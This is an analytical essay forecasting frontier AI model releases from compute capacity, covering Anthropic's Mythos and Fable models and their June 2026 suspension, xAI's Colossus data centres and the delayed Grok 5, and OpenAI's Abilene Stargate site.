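Anthropic is a useful test because it relies heavily on Google and Amazon chips. In late 2025, Nesov believed its Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were the largest flagship models, with several trillion parameters each, because both companies had enough large-memory systems to serve them, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had to be smaller. Google was about to install around a gigawatt of Ironwood chips, which Anthropic could also use. Nesov therefore thought both companies might have flagships with tens of trillions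 of parameters at the end of 2026 or the start of 2027, and guessed they would be Gemini 4 and Opus 5.

Anthropic did move up to a larger class of model in 2026, but it released Fable 5 about half a year earlier than Nesov predicted. The guess about the name was also wrong, since Opus 5 came out in July as the cheaper model.

The size is harder to check. Nesov later estimated that Mythos 5 has about 10 trillion parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active at a time, and used 1.3e27 FLOP of pretraining compute. That would be about 60 times GPT-4's compute and would put the model at the bottom of the predicted range. But Nesov estimated the parameter count partly from the memory of the available systems, so it can't also be evidence that memory limits model size.

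The compute figure can at least be compared with Anthropic's supply of chips. At 40% utilisation, about 310,000 H100s would need four months to perform 1.3e27 FLOP. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI told its investors in April 2026 that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and OpenAI had 1.9. If Anthropic's chips did as much work per watt as OpenAI's, 1.4 gigawatts was equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s, and the run would have needed about a quarter of them. That share is large but believable, since GPT-4.5's cluster was a tenth to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. The true share was probably higher, because Anthropic must have trained Mythos by around the end of 2025, when some of that capacity had only just arrived.

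Prices offer another rough check. By a common rule, the best number of active parameters grows with the square root of training compute, so four times the compute gives a model that is twice as big and costs about twice as much per token to run. Fable 5's price was twice that of Opus 4.8, which would fit a training run with about four times the compute. But *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost about half as much as Mythos Preview had two months earlier. The underlying model probably didn't halve in size in that time, so price depends on much besides size, including how scarce chips are.

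OpenAI expected Anthropic to have seven to eight gigawatts before the end of 2027. Part of the increase will come from a deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. OpenAI had an interest in understating its rival's capacity, and other forecasts for Anthropic were higher. Nesov forecast about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 10 at the end of 2027. With that much capacity, the range of possible training runs is too wide to predict much about the next Claude.

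### Cyber risk or scarce compute

Anthropic has said that it restricted Mythos in April purely for safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, recalls that the company at first considered the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI promoted a different explanation in an investor memo, citing an analysis by Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery. Thompson raised the possibility that Anthropic lacked the capacity to offer Mythos to everyone.

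OpenAI was not a neutral source, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Decoder thought the memo was probably a response to Mythos. But Anthropic's reply didn't settle the matter, because it referred reporters to its finance chief's remarks on the Google and Broadcom deal, which would bring no new capacity until 2027. A month later, Lee (2026) found in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that the accusation had grown louder, partly because Anthropic's services had become unreliable.

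Some events in June support OpenAI's explanation. Subscribers could use Fable 5 without spending extra credits only until 22 June. Anthropic planned to return it to regular subscriptions once it had enough capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Capacity was evidently still tight two months after the preview.

The stronger evidence supports Anthropic's explanation. A company that is only short of chips can charge a high price and limit how much each customer uses, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, without turning ordinary customers away. Anthropic also still restricts Mythos 5.2 while selling the same underlying model to everyone as Fable 5.2. A Mythos user needs about as many chips as a Fable user, so a shortage can't explain why only Mythos users have to apply for access. Cyber risk was probably the main reason for the restriction,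 though Anthropic might have struggled to serve everyone in April even without that risk.

The restriction was also short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. A forecaster who knew the model's size and the number of chips would still have had to guess how long the safeguards would take.

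### The suspension of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown the next day in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

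The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. From what the company had heard, the method mostly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

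Negotiations took more than two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring access for everyone on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. In return, the company agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reported.

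No compute plan could have predicted the suspension, since Anthropic had just as many chips on 13 June as on 11 June. Watching the government closely would have helped only a little. Anthropic had worked with US officials on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so an outsider could reasonably have thought that the review was over. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline.

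The suspension made the wording of prediction market contracts more important again. A contract on whether Anthropic would release Fable 5 by 30 June should have paid out on 9 June, but one on whether the public could use the model on 30 June should have paid nothing.

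## Grok 5 and the Colossus data centres

Since late 2025, xAI has had more than enough chips to train a successor to Grok 4, but as of 7 December 2026 it had not released Grok 5. Elon Musk, the company's founder, first promised the model for the end of 2025.

### The first Colossus, Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI leased an old appliance factory in Memphis on 22 March 2024 and had 100,000 H100s running there 122 days later. A new 100-megawatt data centre usually takes about two years, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a June 2026 filing for the company's share sale. xAI saved time by reusing a building, generating much of its own power from gas and leasing equipment, as Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* explains. It named the site Colossus and doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

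Grok 3 came out in February 2025, ten days before GPT-4.5, and was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 1e26 FLOP. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch's data, lists it at about 3.2e26, or 15 times GPT-4. The first Colossus cluster could have done that in 93 days:

100,000 × 1e15 × 0.40 × 8e6 ≈ 3.2e26 FLOP

Grok 3 came out just under seven months after the cluster started up, within the usual range of five months to a year, so a forecast based on the start-up date would have been about right.

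Grok 4 followed in July 2025. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5e26 FLOP to train it, at a cost of roughly $500 million. A slide at the launch seemed to show that Grok 4 had as much reinforcement learning as pretraining, which no company had claimed before. Epoch's totals imply a smaller share. If Grok 4 used the same base model as Grok 3, reinforcement learning would have taken about 1.8e26 FLOP, or 36% of the total. The slide may have compared chip time instead of FLOP, since chips do less arithmetic per hour during reinforcement learning. Even at 1.8e26 FLOP, reinforcement learning would have used 57% as much compute as the base model, nearly twice Epoch's upper bound on that ratio for OpenAI's o3.

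### Colossus 2

xAI bought a warehouse elsewhere in Memphis on 26 February 2025 for a second, larger site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* tracks its growth from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. IT power is the power available to the computing hardware, without the cooling.

| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
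| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

SpaceX advertises that the first cluster at Colossus 2 took 91 days and the second 64. However, the 122 days for the original Colossus run from the start of the lease, and the equivalent count for Colossus 2, from the site's purchase to Epoch's October date, is 235 days. That is still fast, but adding 91 days to the next site's purchase date would give a forecast that is months too early.

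Musk's statements about Colossus 2 were less reliable than Epoch's. In January 2026 he said it had reached a gigawatt. 3DTested reported that Epoch found cooling for only about 350 megawatts and expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May. The site got close to a gigawatt in mid-June, about a month after Epoch's forecast and about five months after Musk's claim.

In September Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre. By 6 November Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, had passed it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so it is uncertain which site is larger.

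Epoch AI measures a data centre's capacity by the number of GPT-4-scale training runs it could do each month, which is easier to picture than megawatts. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at 23, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. Fairwater then had about 370,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's count. Colossus 2 now has three times as many, which would give 69 runs a month. Calculating the number directly, with the usual 40% utilisation, gives 56. At either rate, the site could do as much computation as GPT-4's three-month training run in about half a day.

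### When the chips implied a new model

The same dates can be used to forecast Grok 5. Suppose xAI started a four-month pretraining run as soon as each stage of Colossus 2 was ready, and then needed the usual two to seven months before release:

| Chips used | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Implied release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster, from October 2025 | 1.2e27 | 2.3 | April–September 2026 |
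| Both clusters, from April 2026 | 2.3e27 | 4.6 | October 2026–March 2027 |
| Whole site, from June 2026 | 4.6e27 | 9 | December 2026–May 2027 |

xAI did release a new model in the first of these windows. Grok 4.5 had a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, three times the size of the one that was then answering most Grok users, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Musk announced the base in late May, and PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) gave 9 July as the public release date. That is a pre-release period of only about six weeks. The compute forecast was therefore reasonable for a new base model but wrong about the name, as with GPT-5.5.

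If Grok 5 needs the whole site, it isn't late yet by this calculation. It is very late by Musk's.

### Musk's forecasts

Musk said in August 2025 that Grok 5 would come out before the end of the year and be "crushingly good". Soon afterwards he said that training would start in a few weeks, according to Teslarati. That left about three months for pretraining, post-training and testing. The fastest known cases took five months, so public information was enough to doubt the date.

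At an investment conference on 14 November 2025, Elon Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4, and gave it a 10% chance of reaching AGI. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) recounts this and most of the later history. By August 2026, the target for its release was the end of that year, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models.

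| Date of forecast | Forecast for Grok 5 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Before the end of 2025 | xAI released Grok 4.1 in November |
| Late 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Grok 4.3 came out in April |
| 8 April 2026 | No date; models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters in training | Grok 4.5 came out in July |
| August 2026 | Before the end of 2026, after Grok 4.6 and 4.7 | Grok 4.6 came out in August; no Grok 5 by 7 December |
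| 14 September 2026 | No date; may surpass everything then available | Still open |
| 10 November 2026 | Should pass Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months | Open until about 10 February 2027 |

Every dated forecast put Grok 5 at most about five months away, and fifteen months after the first forecast, it was still expected in two or three months. A forecaster would have done better to treat Musk's "a few months" as meaning that the date was unknown.

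Musk's comparisons with other models were more sober, at least by the autumn. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that in September he rated Grok 4.7 about level with Claude Opus 5 and thought Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Fable. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) covers a 10 November post in which he admitted that the then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. His forecast that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 is also modest by his standards, since Anthropic already sells a stronger model.

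Grok 4.8 has also been delayed. Musk said in mid-September that its training would finish that week. In mid-November some users got early access, and he expected one or two more weeks of polishing, which have now passed. Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, traces a rumour of a 9 December launch to a pale "9" in a teaser image, but the company has not confirmed the date. In June Musk had also promised a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year.

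### Why Grok 5 is late

A shortage of power explains the first missed dates but not the later ones. Colossus 2 had only 239 megawatts from October 2025 until about April 2026, and even a training run that started in October would not normally have led to a release before April. Power then grew quickly, and by June 2026 Epoch found enough generation for about 900 megawatts of computing at Colossus 2 alone. In 2025, the main turbine supplier had expected to have 1.1 gigawatts running for all of xAI's sites by the second quarter of 2027, according to SemiAnalysis.

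A model of the announced size doesn't need all those chips either. By one rule of thumb, a model with about 7 trillion parameters, one in eight of them active at a time, should be trained with 5e26 FLOP. xAI already used that much to train Grok 4, and the first cluster at Colossus 2 could supply it in 52 days. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need about twice as much, or three and a half months on the same cluster. xAI may want to train for longer than the rule suggests, but it could have trained and released either model by now.

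How xAI divided the chips matters more. In April Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once. An equal split of the site's 556,000 H100-equivalents would have given each model 79,000, enough for 3.3e26 FLOP in four months, or about the compute used to train Grok 3 more than a year earlier. The largest models presumably received more than an equal share, but a forecaster who assigned the whole site to Grok 5 would have greatly overestimated its compute.

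The most discussed explanation is that xAI rented its chips to competitors. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, including all of the original Colossus, and Google has contracted for about 110,000 more from October 2026. Together, these make up 56% of the roughly 770,000 GPUs that Measured AI counts across xAI's sites. The coding company Cursor, which SpaceX has since bought, and the start-up Reflection AI also use Colossus 2. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that computing leases helped raise SpaceX's AI revenue to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than twice what the AI business earned in all of 2025.

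But this started too late to be the original cause. Anthropic's lease began in May 2026, when xAI had already missed two deadlines. Measured AI suggests instead that xAI had chips to rent because its own models weren't using them, and I see no reason in the numbers to disagree. The leases may well be slowing Grok 5 now, though, because xAI earns over a billion dollars a month from a rival and so has less reason to take those chips back for an uncertain training run.

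Serving Grok's own users probably isn't the problem. About 117 million people a month used its AI features in March 2026, compared with roughly a billion for ChatGPT, and until the summer most of them got a model with only half a trillion parameters. Grok 5 would be much more expensive to serve, but xAI has suitable hardware. If stored conversations get as much memory as the model's weights, a model with 6 trillion parameters needs 12 terabytes and fits in one GB200 rack, while one with 10 trillion would just fill a GB300 rack.

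There is much better evidence of trouble inside the company. In March 2026 the last two of the eleven researchers who co-founded xAI with Musk left within days of each other. Musk had just written that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was rebuilding it from the foundations. According to The Signal, executives from SpaceX and Tesla assessed the remaining staff and dismissed some of them. This happened in the quarter when Grok 5 was due. Nobody outside the company can say how many months this delayed the model, but training a very large model depends on people who know why earlier runs failed.

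Musk said in December that xAI's engineers had also spent six to eight months rewriting its training, reinforcement learning and inference software in C and C++, with help from people who had worked on Starlink and Starship. Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, was trained on the new software. xAI may therefore have tested it on a smaller model before risking it on Grok 5, or restarted Grok 5's training to use it.

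A restart would also explain why Grok 5 has taken so long. If training began in the autumn of 2025, as Musk promised, it had been going for at least six months when SpaceX told investors in May that Grok 5 "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It was still in training in August, which would exceed the limit of about nine months beyond which a run isn't worth continuing. xAI probably either started much later than Musk said or started again, though it hasn't confirmed either.

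The evidence on post-training is mixed. Musk complained in March that xAI's coding tools couldn't keep up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and in September he said that Grok 4.7 still needed fixes to how it handled images and other media. Grok 4.8 has been in post-training and testing for about twelve weeks. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 scored 59 on an Artificial Analysis index of agent tasks in August, level with Claude Opus 5 and ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI can evidently post-train a competitive model, but its rivals released better ones within weeks, which raised the standard for a model that Musk had promised would be the smartest in the world.

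### What a Grok 5 contract was worth

Anyone who bet on Musk's promised release dates for Grok 5 would have lost money. Any prediction-market contract that required a public release by the end of 2025, or by the end of any month up to November 2026, paid nothing.

Two of his deadlines have passed without a release, and he will almost certainly miss the third, at the end of December. Counting all three as misses, Laplace's rule gives the next deadline a 1 in 5 chance of being met, so a contract on a release by 10 February 2027 would start at about 20 cents.

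Most of the other evidence suggests a lower probability. Grok 4.8 isn't out, Musk has talked about a Grok 4.9 before Grok 5, and nobody has announced that Grok 5 has finished pretraining. If it finished today and then took as long as Grok 4.8 already has, it would come out in March. If it took only six weeks, as Grok 4.5 did, it could still come out in January. A probability of about 10% seems fair for a release by 10 February, and considerably more by the end of May, when the window for a run on the whole site closes.

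## The Abilene data centre from announcement to training run

OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, is the best-documented case of a compute plan that led to a released model. The companies building it announced budgets and dates, outsiders tracked construction in satellite images, and OpenAI later identified a model it had trained there.

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* announced a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in US computing infrastructure for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The target capacity was 10 gigawatts.

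Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, began clearing land around the end of May 2024, nearly eight months before the Stargate announcement, so a forecast that counts from the announcement starts too late. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene Texas data center campus*, Oracle originally planned to lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use.

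In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) described the full plan for eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts. The first two buildings, with a little over 200 megawatts, would get power in the first half of 2025, and the other six would be finished in mid-2026. Each building would hold up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s".

Taken literally, that number is far too high, because an NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips and 50,000 racks would contain 3.6 million. "GB200" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a single chip or a board with two. The power supply shows that here it means a single chip. Each building has 103 megawatts for computing, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip if it holds 50,000 chips. If it held 100,000, each would get about 1 kilowatt, less than the 1.2 kilowatts that one chip draws by itself. The first two buildings therefore hold about 100,000 chips between them.

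### What 100,000 chips can train

Each of these chips has a peak of about 2.5e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, four months of training gives:

100,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.40 × 1.04e7 ≈ 1e27 FLOP

That is about 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The figure would roughly double if OpenAI used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, but utilisation usually falls with 8-bit numbers. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports 54% utilisation with 16-bit numbers and 39.5% with 8-bit ones in tests on 128 H100s, so the 8-bit format made training only 46% faster. If the same ratio holds at Abilene, 40% utilisation in 16-bit would become about 29% in 8-bit.

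| Length of run | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 8-bit, 29% utilisation | 8-bit, 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.8e26 (37 × GPT-4) | 1.1e27 (54 ×) | 1.6e27 (74 ×) |
| 4 months | 1.0e27 (50 ×) | 1.5e27 (72 ×) | 2.1e27 (99 ×) |
| 5½ months | 1.4e27 (68 ×) | 2.1e27 (100 ×) | 2.9e27 (136 ×) |
| 9 months | 2.3e27 (111 ×) | 3.4e27 (163 ×) | 4.7e27 (223 ×) |

Under the hundredfold rule, the first two buildings could just about train a true successor to GPT-4, but only with 8-bit numbers or an unusually long run. A 4-bit format would double the chips' peak speed again. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* mentions a 550-billion-parameter model that the company pretrained in 4-bit. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which format it uses for its largest runs, so 1e27 is a reasonable central figure but could easily be too low by a factor of two.

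All of these totals also assume that the whole cluster works on one model.

### Nesov's estimates from spring 2025

Nesov's early forecast for GPT-5 assumed at least 200,000 chips at Abilene, based on a statement by Crusoe that each building would host 100,000. By spring 2025 he was using the lower number and had reached the same 1e27 FLOP, or 2e27 in 8-bit. He also estimated the site's cost and when it would be ready, and these estimates can be compared with the record in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026).

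| | Nesov, spring 2025 | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 chips running | Summer 2025 | 24 December 2025 |
| Cost of the first two buildings | About $6 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Chips on the whole site | 430,000–500,000 during 2026 | About 400,000 by 1 November 2026 |
| Cost of the whole site | $25–30 billion | $31.2 billion |

These are good estimates for a site still under construction. The estimated cost was slightly too low and the estimated number of chips slightly too high, but the only error that matters much for forecasting a model was not predicting the four to six months' delay to the first 100,000 chips.

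Nesov was more accurate than some of the press. In March 2025 Bloomberg reported that Abilene would have 16,000 GB200s by that summer and 64,000 by the end of 2026. Nesov thought this was far too few for a training site and suspected that the report was counting boards with several chips each. Even at two chips per board, 64,000 boards would be 128,000 chips, about a third of what Epoch now estimates.

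One sceptic asked that spring whether investors would pay for a much larger run after the disappointment of GPT-4.5. Nesov answered that OpenAI and its partners had already raised the money for Abilene, mostly from SoftBank. Funding is useful to check for any compute plan, because a site that is funded and half built is much more likely to be finished than one that has only been announced.

### Why the chips were not ready on delivery

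Oracle delivered the first GB200 racks in June 2025. On 22 July, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) said that the company had recently begun "early training and inference workloads" on them. This did not necessarily mean that OpenAI was already training its next big model.

OpenAI's "early" workloads at Abilene were presumably experiments, small runs and tests of the equipment, and almost certainly didn't include a large training run. Four weeks later, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed one on GB200 racks. Even the most advanced operators still relied on Nvidia's older H100s and H200s, or on Google's chips.

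The main hardware problem was the copper backplane, the wiring that joins the 72 chips in a rack. It remained unreliable even after extensive testing, and the tools for finding the fault were poor.

Software was the other problem. Engineers have to rewrite much of the code that runs on the chips to suit each new design, and this continues for years. On the H100, better software alone raised utilisation from 34% to 54% during 2024, when the chip had already been on sale for more than a year. If the first 100,000 chips at Abilene ran at 34%, a four-month run would give 8.8e26 FLOP, and at 54% it would give 1.4e27. (Those percentages come from small clusters. Meta got 41% on 16,000 H100s.)

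A company also has a financial reason to wait. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 chip costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so training on H100s is cheaper until the GB200 is about 1.6 times as fast in practice. They expected the software to improve considerably by the end of 2025, and described the GB200's start as only slightly slower than that of earlier generations.

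That forecast seems to have been right. Eassa's *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA* says that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, released that December, on both H100-generation chips and GB200 racks. By the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, NVIDIA had reported that it and OpenAI had brought up the first cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips, and that the cluster had completed "multiple large-scale training runs".

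OpenAI has said little about how much time it lost. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, the interviewer suggested that a "hard pickup" of Nvidia's hardware had made it harder to release very large models on time, but that it was working now. Brockman replied "Yes, yes" and moved on to another subject. He seems to have agreed, but a two-word answer to a leading question is weak confirmation. Sam Altman gave more detail in March 2026, mentioning supply-chain trouble and a "crazy weather event" that had brought the site down for a while.

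### Announced and delivered capacity

The table compares the original schedule with Epoch AI's estimates of when each building's chips were running. Most of the due dates come from Crusoe, and the one for Buildings 3 and 4 comes from building permits. IT power and H100-equivalents are running totals for the site.

| Buildings | Due | Chips running | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
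| 1 | First half of 2025 | 26 September 2025 | 103 MW | 127,000 |
| 2 | First half of 2025 | 24 December 2025 | 206 MW | 255,000 |
| 3 and 4 | March 2026 | 23 May 2026 | 412 MW | 509,000 |
| 5 and 6 | Mid-2026 | By 10 September 2026 | 618 MW | 764,000 |
| 7 and 8 | Mid-2026 | 1 November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

The chips came into use roughly two to six months after the due dates. Some of this was ordinary delay. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that Buildings 3 and 4 were still not online in June 2026, so Epoch's May date might be slightly early. But Crusoe's due dates were also for buildings with power, and the chips still have to be installed once the power is on.

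Abilene was quick for a large construction project, taking two years and five months from the first land clearing to the estimated completion of all eight buildings. Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* cites an engineering professor who thought a one-gigawatt data centre could take three to ten years.

The plan's 1.2 gigawatts is the power for the whole finished site, and the table's 824 megawatts is the IT power alone. Companies use both measures, often without saying which. A forecaster who divided 1.2 gigawatts by 2.1 kilowatts per chip would expect more than 570,000 chips at Abilene, which is over 40% too many.

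The gap is much wider for Stargate as a whole. On 29 April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the project had passed its 10-gigawatt goal more than two years early, counting capacity that OpenAI had secured. A week earlier, Oracle had written that 200 megawatts were operating at Abilene, which is about 300 megawatts for the whole facility. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey published that month, reported no operating capacity at the other six US sites. So about 3% of the announced capacity was running at the Stargate sites, although OpenAI had plenty of computers elsewhere.

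According to press reports in early March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle also dropped a planned expansion of about 600 megawatts at Abilene. 3DTested's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* gives one reported reason, that Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips would be shipping before the site had power for the expansion. Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect" on 9 March.

The core of the story was true. On 27 March Crusoe (2026) announced a 900-megawatt campus next door for Microsoft, with power for the first building due in mid-2027. Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts but then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. The original eight buildings went ahead, so the change did not affect any model OpenAI could train in 2026. Later forecasts could overestimate OpenAI's capacity, however, because the images will eventually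 show 2.1 gigawatts at Abilene, including Microsoft's 900 megawatts.

OpenAI had also spoken of spending $1.4 trillion on infrastructure before the end of the decade, but by March 2026 it had cut this to about $600 billion, according to Tangermann, whose article draws on reporting by CNBC. OpenAI's own statement in April gave no total and said only that its financing and partnerships "may evolve". The $1.4 trillion and $600 billion figures may not cover quite the same things, so "more than halved" could exaggerate the change.

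Abilene cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that price, the reduced sum of $600 billion would buy 23 gigawatts, more than twice Stargate's original goal. Newer chips will probably cost more per gigawatt, so the sum would probably buy less. The cut mainly affects models from 2028 onwards, because OpenAI will train its next few models on chips that its partners have already installed or ordered.

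### How outsiders check a data centre

Satellite images show a data centre's cooling equipment but not the chips inside. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the chillers around a building give a good idea of how much computing it can support. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that analysts combine these images with permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity.

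The dates come from comparing images over time. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, free satellite images are sharp enough to show land being cleared and walls going up, and more detailed ones show roofs and equipment. Epoch also looked at the car parks at Abilene. In September 2025, the cars beside Building 1 were neatly parked, while Building 2 still had trucks and construction machinery around it. Epoch took its 24 December date for Building 2 from a Texas state filing on the completion of four data halls, then checked that the building looked finished in a January image.

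Cleanview used permits to identify gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts at the Abilene site, and satellite images to follow their construction from December 2024 to January 2026. SynMax, another monitoring company, flew drones with thermal cameras and confirmed that the first two buildings were giving off heat. Thermal images are the most direct of these three kinds of evidence that a data centre is operating, because a building can look complete from above while its halls are still empty.

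On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI mistakenly reported that four of the eight buildings were running, with 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in an image from 24 March, although few cars were parked beside them. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 22 April, after Oracle's post about 200 megawatts, Epoch cut the estimate to two buildings. Epoch also moved the expected date for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November.

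For five days, then, anyone who used the best public source would have thought Abilene had twice as much compute as it did. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company statements aren't enough alone, and that images provide an independent check. At Abilene, a company statement was also needed to correct the interpretation of the images.

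The latest figures are also less certain than they look. Oracle said on 10 September that the customer had six of the buildings. Epoch estimated the date for the last two by noting that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, then adding the seven months it thought Building 3 had needed from that point. A quarter of the site's estimated compute depends on that comparison. Epoch now thinks Building 3 took eight months, which would move the date to late November.

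### From the first rack to a released model

At BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit on 11 March 2026, Altman said that OpenAI was "training right now on the first site in Abilene" and that he expected the result to be "the best model in the world, hopefully by a lot" (transcript in Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*; date from BlackRock, *2026 Infrastructure Summit*, 2026). He described a researcher typing one command and an "unbelievable number" of GPUs starting on a single computation, which sounds like pretraining.

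He did not name the model, and some people assumed it was GPT-6. GPT-5.5 is more likely. OpenAI said in April that it had trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, and The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported in March that the company had finished pretraining it. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra at the Texas site, but *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that Astra's pretraining used more than 100,000 GPUs, and Abilene had only about 100,000 running until late May. Astra is still possible, since OpenAI could have added chips during the run.

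If Altman meant GPT-5.5, its pretraining ended between 11 and 31 March. A run of three to five and a half months would have started between late September and the end of December 2025. Building 1 was full at the beginning of that period, but Building 2 wasn't full until near the end, so OpenAI probably started the run before the whole cluster was ready.

This also gives a rough ceiling on GPT-5.5's pretraining compute. Suppose the run started in late September on the 50,000 chips in Building 1, then used all 100,000 from 24 December to 11 March. At 40% utilisation, the first stage would contribute 3.8e26 FLOP and the second 6.7e26, for a total of about 1e27. The true figure is probably lower. If Nvidia's cluster of 100,000 chips was the one at Abilene, it had completed several large runs by April, and they can't all have used every chip for months.

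| Step at Abilene | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing to first racks | 31 May 2024 to June 2025 | 12–13 months |
| First racks to 50,000 chips | June to 26 September 2025 | 3–4 months |
| First racks to 100,000 chips | June to 24 December 2025 | 6–7 months |
| 100,000 chips to a major training run | 24 December 2025 to 11 March 2026 at the latest | 0–11 weeks |
| End of pretraining to release of GPT-5.5 | March to 23 April 2026 | 3–6 weeks |

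The fourth row is the most surprising, because making a new cluster reliable should take weeks or months. At Abilene, engineers seem to have done that work while the chips were still arriving. They had racks to practise on from June, and by December they had spent half a year finding faults. A company that received all its chips at once would have to do this work after delivery.

The last row depends on whether Altman meant GPT-5.5. If he did, the pre-release period was shorter than the usual two to seven months, as it was for Grok 4.5. If he meant another model, pretraining could have finished somewhat before 11 March, and the pre-release period would be longer.

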